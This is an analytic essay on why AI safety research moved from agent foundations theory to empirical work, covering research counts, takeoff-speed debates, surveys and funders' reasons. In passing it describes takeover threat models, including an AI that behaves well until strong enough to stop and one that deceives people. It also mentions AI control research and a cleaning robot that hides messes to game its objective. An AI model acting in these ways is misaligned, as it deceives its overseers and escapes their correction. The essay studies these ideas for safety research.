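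That figure is hard to believe, though. The number of preprints in the collection falls after 2019, so most of the 707 would have to date from 2018 and 2019, at perhaps 300 a year. Riedel and Deibel, whose list supplied many of them, had found only 92 formal technical papers for 2019. The collection probably contains more early work than the paper suggests, possibly including posts from the older forum.

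### Broader counts of safety research

The field is much larger under a definition that ignores motivation. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, counts any research on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes work on biased data, on explaining a system's decisions and on inputs designed to fool it. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and the observatory then trained a classifier to apply the definition to English-language AI research.

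ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022, or 2% of all AI research. That is about 5,000 a year, roughly 70 times the yearly average in the most complete part of Riedel and Deibel's database. Algorithmic fairness and gender bias are among the prominent topics in ETO's articles. ETO's later figures, covering 2019–2024, include the engineering company Robert Bosch among the ten companies with the most safety articles.

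Agent foundations work can make up only a small share of such a total. Even if all 988 foundations articles from Kirchner and colleagues were added to the 30,000, they would make up only 3%. Most of them would not be counted, because the total covers academic literature rather than forum posts.

The definition also tends to exclude theory. ETO normally excludes research agendas, which would rule out MIRI's 2014 agenda. An article is less likely to qualify if it mainly reframes a problem or raises questions for later research, and it doesn't qualify if its relevance to AI is unclear. *Logical Induction* might be excluded for unclear relevance, since it concerns mathematical statements rather than any AI system in use.

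The total is also approximate. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the number for 2018–2023 at about 45,000, but describes the definition as very broad and warns that the classifier sometimes includes articles that don't fit it.

### Papers at machine learning conferences

A count from 2026 uses a narrower definition but covers only three large machine learning conferences: ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which hadn't yet taken place. It classed 2,328 as AI safety papers and assigned each a single topic. Only 27 were about agent foundations, compared with 657 about interpretability and 298 about adversarial robustness.

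Agent foundations therefore makes up 1.2% of the safety papers, but this figure mostly reflects the years after 2022, when safety research grew rapidly. The conferences accepted only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, 5% of the total. The published breakdown combines all eight years, so it does not give the share of agent foundations papers for 2019–2022. That share would be 24% if all 27 came from those years, which is very unlikely. The largest topic in 2020–2022 was adversarial robustness, which Riedel and Deibel mostly left out.

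Conferences are also a poor place to look for agent foundations research, because much of it appeared as forum posts or technical reports, which the count leaves out. The count misses some experimental work for the same reason. For example, it includes only nine papers on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022 and 8.3% in 2026. Most of the growth came from authors without a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available. Headcounts that start from safety organisations, such as McAleese's, would miss most of this research.

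### Recorded events

The 2026 LessWrong dataset, which also supplied some of the grant totals discussed earlier, lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an institute, the publication of an important paper or the award of a grant. Its compiler calculated what share of each period's events fell into each broad area of work. "Foundations and strategy" fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026.

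The 67% is six of only nine events. The six appear to be the founding of the Future of Humanity Institute and three other groups that worked on large risks or long-term strategy, the founding of MIRI, and MIRI's turn to mathematical research in 2013. Only the two MIRI events are about agent foundations, so its share would be 22%. Even 22% is too high, because the compiler dates MIRI's founding to 2005, when research was only part of the Singularity Institute's work. Without that event, agent foundations would account for one of eight events, or 13%.

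The category combines agent foundations with value learning, forecasting and "macrostrategy", or general reasoning about risks to humanity's future. Macrostrategy alone accounts for 10 of the 27 events in 2013–2016. Much of the fall from 67% to 6% may therefore reflect changes in strategy research rather than technical theory.

Foundations and strategy account for 6% of the 82 events in 2024–2026, or about five events. The only one listed under agent foundations is the 2024 move by MIRI, the field's main organisation, from technical research to communications and policy. Governance accounts for 26 of the 82 events, many of them laws and international summits. Leaving out all 26 would raise the share for foundations and strategy to about 9%.

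The dataset is less informative about the years in between. Of 33 events in 2022 and 2023, 26 concern building up the field, governance, evaluations, interpretability or AI control. At most seven, or 21%, concern any other work, including agent foundations and strategy.

The number of events is a poor measure of how much research people do. An institute's founding counts as one event, even if the institute employs researchers for 20 years. All five events before 2013 are foundings, compared with about 28% of those in 2024–2026, so the early and late percentages describe different kinds of activity. The compiler warned that the totals reflect how much the dataset had collected rather than how much had happened, and that it covers recent years in far more detail.

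Some of the recent entries come from sources that other estimates also use. The compiler took research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from the Shallow reviews, and new organisations from an analysis of the field's growth that appears to be McAleese's. The dataset's low figure for foundations in those years is therefore not independent evidence for the headcounts.

The same compiler also searched preprints for phrases associated with each area. The phrase "agent foundations" barely appears before 2024, which the compiler attributed to the phrase being newer than the research. A search for that phrase can miss papers whose authors called their subject decision theory or logical uncertainty.

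## What is known about how takeoff expectations changed

Agent foundations lost ground to machine learning work on most measures of money and staff after 2014. One common explanation is that safety researchers stopped expecting a fast takeoff. This is hard to test because there is little evidence of what those researchers believed in 2014 and in 2022. The evidence consists of essays and debates by a few prominent people, surveys that mostly covered other people or other topics, and the impressions of people who followed the field.

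### The debate up to 2014

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with better general intelligence than people would also be better at building AI, so it would soon design a smarter AI, which would design one smarter still. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) summarised this as a scenario in which an AI able to take over the world might emerge within weeks or even hours.

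Hanson thought progress comes from many small innovations spread across the economy, so no project was likely to get far ahead of everyone else. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains.

The two men debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI published the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It includes Yudkowsky's 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He treated intelligence as an investment and asked how much further an AI would improve if it used its abilities to improve itself. Part of his evidence came from evolution. Human brains differ fairly little from chimpanzee brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. He took this to mean that a small improvement in design can bring a very large gain in ability.

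Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. AI Impacts reports that Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Tom Adamczewski, who studied the book's reasoning while at the Future of Humanity Institute, found that much of it depends on a sudden jump in ability. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), he listed three claims that need such a jump: that a single AI could become powerful enough to overcome all opposition, that people could not solve the problem by trial and error, and that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. If progress were gradual, weaker AIs would presumably try to deceive people first and get caught.

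These works record what the most prominent writers at two institutes argued, but not how many of their colleagues agreed. Hanson was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, so people close to the field disagreed about takeoff from the beginning.

### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano (2018) made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In a slow takeoff, people would therefore live through several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme changes.

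Christiano argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have nearly as much impact. Somebody would therefore build the weaker system first, and it would transform the world before the stronger one arrived. He thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

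Christiano considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. If AI just short of human level is as useless as a chimpanzee at science and industry, the next step will come as a shock. But he expected usefulness to increase more smoothly in AI than it did in evolution, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers will try to make every system as useful as possible.

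Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for precedents of sudden progress. By 2020 they had found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Both sides can cite this result, since very large jumps do happen but a deliberate search found only ten.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay in a conversation with him on the chat service Discord on 14 September 2021, and MIRI published the exchange later that year. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* contrasts Christiano's "soft takeoff", in which AI has already changed the world by the time it reaches human level, with Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", in which human-level AI arrives as a sudden break.

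Yudkowsky argued that an earlier system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano had also argued that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, arguing that a tiny change in the AI can make an enormous difference to the outcome. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.999 further improvements of the same size, one improvement leads to a total of about 1,000 and the process dies out. If the average is 1.001, the total can grow without limit.

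He also rejected world output as a measure, because he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep even very capable AI from showing up in economic statistics. For example, an AI that could design a vaccine in an hour would still have to wait for approval. He therefore expected growth to stay close to its usual rate until AI suddenly killed everyone.

Few people in this dispute gave probabilities. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. In a forum discussion, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance at 70% by the ordinary definition but about 85% by Christiano's test. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky would give 80% to a hard takeoff, 5% to a soft one and 15% to something else.

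The change in definition between 2014 and 2018 is even larger. Christiano expected a slow takeoff to last only a few years, which would make it a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Someone who forecast a three-year takeoff in both years would have rejected a "slow takeoff" in 2014 and might have accepted one in 2018. Christiano's readers noticed the problem. One said the phrase suggested human-level robots walking around for decades, and another often summed up MIRI's view as AI destroying or saving the world within five years of its development. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* similarly complains that the usual terms confuse how smooth progress will be with how soon it will come.

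None of the main figures is known to have changed sides between 2008 and 2021. If anything, Yudkowsky moved further from Hanson, because he thought deep learning had advanced faster and generalised more widely in the 2010s than he had argued in 2008. Christiano became the new leading advocate of the gradualist view. He argued for it without relying on Hanson's focus on copied brains, which had come to look less relevant as machine learning advanced. The fast view still had many supporters in 2018, when Christiano wrote that many people in the safety community strongly disagreed with him.

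### Surveys of machine learning researchers

Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked about takeoff in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They contacted 549 people, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to assume that machines could already do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. The median estimates were 10% and 75%.

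One group in this survey was 72 people who had attended two conferences at Oxford in December 2012 on general AI and its effects. This is probably the closest thing to a poll of the safety community from the early years, although many attendees wanted to build such systems rather than make them safe. Their median estimates were a 5% chance that a takeoff would last two years or less and a 90% chance that it would last 30 years or less. The best-known writing on AI risk at the time described a takeoff lasting weeks or hours.

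Grace and her colleagues put similar questions to people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. In 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted replied. The median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of human-level AI, and a 50% chance within 30 years. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the 30-year estimate was 60%. In both surveys, the median estimate was an 80% chance that AI would greatly speed up technological progress, for example tenfold, within 30 years.

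The team also described an argument for an intelligence explosion. If AI did nearly all research and development, its improvements would speed up further research, and in less than five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The researchers in the 2016 survey rated the chance that this argument was broadly correct as follows:

| Rating | Share of respondents |
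|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

In 2016, half of the machine learning researchers who were asked gave the argument for rapid progress at least a roughly even chance of being correct. The median answer in 2022 was "about even", and in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part in the survey, about half chose that answer or a higher one. These results show no sign that machine learning researchers turned against the idea after 2016.

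Someone who agreed with the survey's argument about feedback might hold either Christiano's view or Yudkowsky's. If economic growth also became ten times faster, rising from 3% to 30% a year over five years, output would then double in about 2.6 years. That would be an intelligence explosion by the survey's definition, but it could easily be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

The samples are also smaller and less representative than they look. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on the surveys that it randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the questions, so only about a quarter of those in the 2023 survey answered the version on human extinction within 100 years. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* warns that people who find the subject silly might not reply to such surveys. Few respondents worked on AI safety, so safety researchers' views could have shifted without changing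 these results.

### Surveys of safety researchers

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the questionnaire for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) to 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers. Seventy-five replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and gave the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible.

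Of the five scenarios, "Superintelligence" was the closest to a fast takeoff. In it, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. The middle half of the answers for this scenario ran from 5% to 20%. The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, so by 2020 these researchers did not treat Bostrom's scenario as the main one, though they may have earlier.

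The survey is also the best available evidence that individual safety researchers changed their minds. Clarke and colleagues found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. But they cautioned that the drop may not mean a fast takeoff seemed less plausible. Respondents may have thought other catastrophes were more likely to happen first.

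A researcher's answer to the survey question could fall without any change in her opinion of a fast takeoff. Suppose she always thought there was a 6% chance of a catastrophe like the one in *Superintelligence*, and at first gave all other AI catastrophes a total of 4%. If she raised that total to 14% after reading about new scenarios, her answer would fall from 60% to 30%, because the question assumes that one of these catastrophes has happened. This probably affected some of the answers, since most of the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

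The 69% figure has other weaknesses. It relies on respondents' memories of their earlier opinions. Respondents also joined the field in different years, so someone who joined in 2019 could report only a year of change. People who had left the field by 2020 probably weren't surveyed. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of two on a scale from zero to six.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran another survey in 2021 and got 44 replies from people at MIRI, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and similar organisations. He asked separately how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Neither question concerned takeoff, but the discussion of his results in *Existential risk from AI survey results*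 includes an example of how the choice of respondents can change an average.

Of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, five worked at MIRI. Their mean answer to the question about unintended behaviour was 80%, compared with 28% for the other 22, so the mean for all 27 was 37%. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. If MIRI's staff had made up the same fraction of Bensinger's respondents, the mean would have been 29%, eight points lower, without any change in people's opinions.

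No known survey put the same question about takeoff to safety researchers in both 2014 and 2022. Combining the existing surveys doesn't show how expectations changed, because people at the 2012 Oxford conferences were asked to estimate how soon machines would far surpass humans, while those in the 2020 survey were asked to explain a catastrophe they were told to assume. The two groups may also have had few members in common. Asking researchers today what they believed in 2014 would help a little, but knowing how AI has developed since then may affect what they remember.

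### Changed minds and changed membership

Even two perfect surveys would not show why the average view had changed. Existing researchers might have changed their minds, or newcomers might have held different views. The field grew so quickly that newcomers alone could have greatly changed the average.

McAleese's steady-growth figures, for example, give 19 technical researchers in 2014 and 237 in 2022. In a hypothetical case, all 19 expected a fast takeoff in 2014 and stayed in the field, and 30% of the 218 newcomers shared their view. The share expecting a fast takeoff would then fall from 100% to 36% by 2022 if none of the original 19 changed their minds, and to 28% if all of them did. With these headcounts, the original researchers can account for at most eight percentage points of the 2022 figure. Researchers who joined later, say in 2017, could also have changed their minds. Separating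 changes of mind from the effect of newcomers would require asking the same people more than once.

Some readers of "Takeoff speeds" reported changing their minds. One moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff, mainly because of the argument about chimpanzees. Another moved the other way, having expected a stronger case from someone of Christiano's ability. A later reviewer wrote that the essay had significantly shifted many people's opinions. However, people who comment on a long post about takeoff are unlikely to be typical of the field.

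The evidence for a change in membership is no better. Adamczewski wrote in 2019 that arguments for AI risk without a sudden jump had recently become prominent. Christiano and Grace, for instance, thought that human values could gradually lose their influence as people handed more of the economy to AIs with other goals. Other writers worried about misuse of AI or about war between great powers. A commenter on the essay suggested that people might have had these concerns all along. Some had surely worried in 2010 that bad people would use AI, the commenter argued, and the field may just have begun to count them as members.

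Richard Ngo's essay *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* raises another possibility, that only the emphasis changed. Critics may have misread the original arguments, or the people making them may have stressed some of their beliefs more than others. Ngo also considered two other explanations and doubted that any of the three was the main cause.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the older arguments in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He described a "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single system with human-like general abilities appears suddenly in a world where AI is otherwise quite limited. If AI develops more smoothly, people should encounter milder versions of its dangers earlier. The interview is good evidence that by 2020 someone at one of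 the field's oldest institutes could publicly doubt the reasoning in its director's book. It doesn't show how many of his colleagues shared his doubts, or whether they had ever found the book convincing.

The arguments people make also don't always show what they expect to happen. Adamczewski said it was often unclear which argument motivated people in the field. One of his readers thought that many of those who worried about a sudden jump had always considered it less than 50% likely, but likely enough to justify preparing for it. If so, even a complete record of what safety researchers wrote about fast takeoff between 2008 and 2022 would overstate how many of them expected it.

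## Whether changing takeoff expectations moved the balance

If takeoff is fast, the AI system that determines humanity's future may differ greatly from any system researchers have tested. Nate Soares, who led MIRI for much of the period, called this danger the "sharp left turn". He argued that when a system's abilities suddenly become far more general, whatever made it behave well before is likely to break. Experiments on weaker systems would then teach researchers little about the one that mattered, and they would need a theory of how such a system reasons before anybody built it.

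If takeoff is slow, the case for experiments is much stronger. Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) explains why he thought the disagreement over takeoff speed mattered for strategy. He expected safety plans to play out in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, while others pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. In Christiano's world, researchers could try a method on one generation of systems, see how it failed and improve it for the next. Researchers and funders who stopped expecting a fast takeoff would therefore have a good reason to move from theory to experiments, and if enough of them did, theory's share of the field would fall.

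### Why a change of view might not change the work

The best choice of research depends on how much difference extra work would make in each kind of takeoff, as well as on which kind is more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, argued that safety researchers should prepare for a fast takeoff even though a slow one would be better for the world. In a slow takeoff, concern about AI would spread and the total amount of safety work might grow a hundredfold or more, so extra work today would add little. In a fast takeoff, there would be much less safety work, so each extra piece would matter more.

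Suppose a slow takeoff brings 100 times as much safety work as a fast one, making an extra piece of work worth one-hundredth as much. A researcher who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 80% should then favour preparing for it by 400 to 1. If she lowers the chance to 20%, the ratio is still 25 to 1, and she should still prepare for a fast takeoff even if a slow one brought only five times as much work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the safety community already followed this advice, and anyone who did could have changed their mind about takeoff without changing their research programme.

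Expecting a slow takeoff also doesn't make every experiment worthwhile, because companies would run into many safety problems in their own products and have commercial reasons to fix them. One safety researcher who came to expect a slow takeoff concluded that, without encouragement, companies would probably adopt simple versions of several well-known safety proposals, such as having AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge their answers. He thought safety researchers should instead look for problems that companies would neglect, which might call for theory or experiments.

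The case for theory is strongest when takeoff is fast but still a long way off, because a fast takeoff favours theory only if researchers have time to finish it. If advanced AI arrives in five years and improves within days, a mathematical programme that needs 30 years will help no more than an experiment on the wrong system.

### Timing

According to Farquhar's figures, MIRI's share of technical spending fell from 100% in 2014 to 39% in 2016, and he forecast little further change in 2017. Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on 24 February 2018, so the best-known argument for a slow takeoff came too late to cause the steepest part of the decline.

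Some people, including Hanson, held similar views earlier, and at least one reader of the 2018 essay already knew Christiano's position. But the fast view was still common in 2018, as Christiano acknowledged, and by then most technical spending already went to other kinds of research.

MIRI's spending nearly doubled between 2014 and 2016. If researchers and donors had abandoned theory because they no longer expected a fast takeoff, MIRI should have lost staff and money. It may have lost a few people. Farquhar wrote for AI Impacts that several key researchers had left non-profits and universities, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, for DeepMind and OpenAI, but he didn't give their reasons.

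As a rough calculation, suppose three people made those moves, each cost $300,000 at a company, and each would otherwise have worked on theory at MIRI for $250,000. If all three had stayed, MIRI's share in 2016 would have been 57% rather than 39%. Even if a new view of takeoff caused all three moves, it would account for less than a third of the fall in MIRI's share from 100%.

The takeoff explanation fits the later years better. Open Philanthropy made its large grants to machine learning groups in 2021 and 2022, after the debate had become prominent, and most of the field's growth in staff came after 2018. But in 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far more capable than earlier ones, and at the end of that year MIRI reported that its undisclosed research had made too little progress. Either event could have turned people towards experiments, whatever they thought about takeoff.

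### Deep learning and its researchers

Deep learning gave safety researchers something to experiment on. If that was the main reason for the shift towards empirical work, such work should have grown quickly once the systems were good enough, even among people with no opinion about takeoff, and theoretical work could have continued alongside it. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein accepted that half of their problem would have to wait for practical systems. Three years later, the backflip experiment relied on deep reinforcement learning methods that had only recently begun to work well.

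*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this opportunity into a research agenda. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Christiano, Steinhardt and two colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any dirt. It might need more guidance than its owner has time to give. It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out new ways to clean. And methods it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

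For each problem, Amodei and his colleagues suggested experiments that a machine learning researcher could begin straight away. They also thought people could discuss accidents productively without raising extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents. A student could therefore work on the agenda without knowing about the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

MIRI's share of technical spending had already dropped to about 70% or less in 2015, before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016. The paper probably did more to give newcomers a common set of problems than to cause the first shift in spending, although people sometimes treat it as the turning point between theory and experiments. Writing on AI Impacts in February 2017, Farquhar still described MIRI's agenda as the largest coherent research project in the field. He wanted the community to develop more senior researchers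 who could take the "Concrete Problems" agenda forward.

Hiring is a related explanation. A company that builds neural networks will usually staff a safety team with people who know how to train them, and a computer science department will fund projects that suit its students. If this was the main cause, theory's share should have fallen because new employers arrived, while the older institutes kept doing the same kind of work. Farquhar's figures fit this well, since companies and universities accounted for most of the increase in technical spending up to 2016.

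The argument for a fast takeoff generated much of the publicity that attracted these newcomers. AI Impacts dates the field's rapid growth from the publication of *Superintelligence*, the best-known book about a fast takeoff. The book may therefore have reduced theory's share by attracting donors and machine learning researchers who then used their own methods.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons for its MIRI grants

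Funders could also have favoured experiments because they thought poorly of the existing theory. In that case, they should have cited the quality and usefulness of the research when explaining their decisions, and given theorists more money when results improved. Open Philanthropy did both in its decisions about MIRI.

Before making its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all of them on agent foundations. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work, but MIRI asked Open Philanthropy not to show the academics the fifth result, an early version of logical induction. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

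The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one thought few computer scientists could have written Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-reference in proof-checking software. Open Philanthropy compared the overall output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It considered giving MIRI $1.5m a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but settled on $500,000.

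If MIRI had received and spent the larger sum, its forecast share of technical spending in 2017 would have been about 46% instead of 37%, assuming that Farquhar's forecast already included the smaller grant. The decision therefore mattered, but it came too late to affect much of the decline up to 2016.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made substantial progress. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this and called its judgment about the agenda's usefulness particularly tentative. The choice of advisers may also have mattered. "Concrete Problems" had six authors, including all four advisers (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano). They were judging MIRI's agenda just after proposing a different one, so it's hard to separate the funder's doubts from the arrival of machine learning researchers.

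According to Open Philanthropy, Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work, possibly because he had thought about the subject for longest. Two years later he published the leading argument for a slow takeoff. If views on takeoff had determined how people judged theory, he should have been among the most sceptical.

Open Philanthropy's explanations of its 2016, 2017 and 2019 grants to MIRI don't mention takeoff. The closest passage in the 2016 explanation is about when and how people will build advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also suspected that safety research works best in close contact with the latest machine learning.

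Open Philanthropy's later grants to MIRI followed changes in its opinion of the organisation. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase to $3.75m largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously been able to find such a supporter. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it was more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. In 2019, it saw much the same advantages and drawbacks as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

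MIRI's case to donors didn't depend on takeoff alone either. In *MIRI update and fundraising case*, MIRI argued that making AI safe could be many times harder than building it, so researchers should start early if they could find relevant problems to study. Someone who expected a slow takeoff could accept that argument.

Despite these explanations, expectations about takeoff may still have influenced the funder. They might have played a larger part in grants to other organisations, or staff might have taken them for granted. In 2017, the person leading Open Philanthropy's technical safety work argued that if researchers lacked some important piece of theory, problems in earlier systems would probably reveal the gap in time. That argument depends on a fairly gradual takeoff, but it was only one of several reasons for his doubts about MIRI's theory. He gave more weight to the promise of training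 AI on human judgments, and put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would be very helpful at about 10%.

At least one later funder did consider takeoff. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, an interdisciplinary research programme. The funder thought basic research might be critical if an intelligence explosion was more likely than he expected, or if advanced AI was further away. The takeoff explanation predicts this link between fast takeoff and basic research. But he doubted that takeoff would be fast, and funded the research as insurance against being wrong.

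### Shorter timelines

People's views about when advanced AI will arrive are separate from their views about how quickly it will improve afterwards. Someone might expect human-level AI in ten years and a takeoff lasting a day, or expect it in 50 years and a takeoff lasting a decade. If shorter timelines caused the shift, even researchers who expected a fast takeoff should have moved towards experiments, because theory would take too long and the dangerous systems would probably resemble existing ones.

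The opinion of Open Philanthropy's advisers supports this explanation more directly than the one about takeoff. Their doubts were greatest for a future in which deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. *Why I funded PIBBSS* implies something similar, since the funder thought basic research would be worth more if there was more time.

However, machine learning researchers' timelines barely changed in the surveys by Grace and her colleagues. Respondents in 2016 gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2061, and those in 2022 gave even odds by 2059. Safety researchers' timelines may have shortened more, particularly after GPT-3, but that would help explain the decline after 2020 rather than the one before 2017.

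Timelines and takeoff are also easy to confuse when people explain their own choices. A researcher who adopts Christiano's view may feel that the important period is closer because it begins with weaker systems, even if her forecast of when the strongest systems will arrive hasn't changed. She could honestly give either timelines or takeoff as her reason for turning to experiments.

### Work that is easier to do

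John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) puts much of the blame on the difficulty of the problems. Wentworth compared safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his view, most of the field works on easy problems whose solutions won't prevent a catastrophe.

His main explanation is a selection effect, in which researchers who get early results tend to stay in the field and keep their funding. He imagined two graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months studying how to find out what an AI system knows when its reports may be false. She learns why the problem is hard, realises that she has made no progress and moves to another field. Bob works on the proposal that AI systems should debate each other and soon has some small results. He feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep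 funding him. Nobody can easily measure whether either of them has reduced the danger.

Selection of this kind could change the field's balance without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose that 50 people start work on theory and 50 on experiments, and that each year 40% of the theorists give up but only 10% of the experimenters do. After three years, about 11 theorists and 36 experimenters would remain. Theory's share would have fallen from 50% to 23%, even if nobody's expectations about takeoff had changed.

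Wentworth thought that people also give up on hard problems before properly trying them. Another of his imaginary researchers, Carol, considers an AI system that can tamper with its own sensors and briefly wonders how to control it without trustworthy feedback. She can't see where to begin, so she returns to an easier version and finds a reason why it is worthwhile. He blamed this tendency partly on recruitment through student groups, which he thought rarely attracted people with the technical skill the hardest problems require, roughly that of a physicist with a recent doctorate.

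Wentworth's explanation doesn't predict exactly how the field would divide between theory and experiments, because a theorist can choose an easy problem and he said explicitly that others besides theorists could make progress on hard ones. The explanation also fits the early figures poorly, because he described student groups as the main source of new researchers in the few years before 2024, long after company teams and university grants had reduced MIRI's share of spending.

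Other researchers disputed the criticism itself. One reviewer thought much of what Wentworth condemned was a sensible preference for problems people could make progress on. The same reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in the MATS training programme, but agreed that AI companies have reasons to believe that safety is easy. Leo Gao pointed out in the comments that bad incentives lead to mostly poor work in many fields, but a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer found the account of avoidance insightful but thought researchers could also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

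In the essay, Wentworth assumed that most safety research was useless and referred readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also accepted that easy problems might be the right ones. The selection effect could therefore be real even if he is wrong about the resulting research.

### People who combined the views differently

Christiano's career is a good test of whether takeoff expectations influenced the choice between theory and empirical work, because he moved in both directions. He went from theory to the backflip experiment, then returned to mathematics at the Alignment Research Center after arguing for a slow takeoff.

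*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticises this return to theory. It expresses respect for Christiano but doubt that elaborate proofs would make deep learning safe, because almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and rough intuitions. That objection is about which methods have worked in machine learning, so it would apply equally if takeoff were fast. The Alignment Research Center also tested the abilities of existing models, so one organisation could pursue both approaches.

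MIRI is a counterexample among those who expected a fast takeoff. Its best-known researcher, Yudkowsky, held that expectation throughout the period, yet in 2016 MIRI added a research programme on machine learning. Open Philanthropy understood that MIRI would spend a significant fraction of its research time on systems descended from existing methods. Much of that programme was theory about machine learning, but a later project was clearly empirical. In late 2021, around the time it published Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano, MIRI offered prize money for a dataset that could train language models to write out their reasoning.

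These examples disprove a strict rule that people who expect a fast takeoff do theory and people who expect a slow one do experiments, but there could still be a weaker tendency. If 70% of those who expected a slow takeoff preferred experiments, compared with 40% of those who expected a fast one, there would be plenty of exceptions, but moving half of all researchers from the fast view to the slow one would still raise the share who preferred experiments by 15 percentage points.

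### Whether the work changed the expectations

Hiring could also have changed takeoff expectations. Machine learning researchers usually see progress as a series of small improvements and may expect it to continue that way. If companies and universities hired many of them for safety work, the average view in the field would move towards a slow takeoff even if that view had played no part in the hiring.

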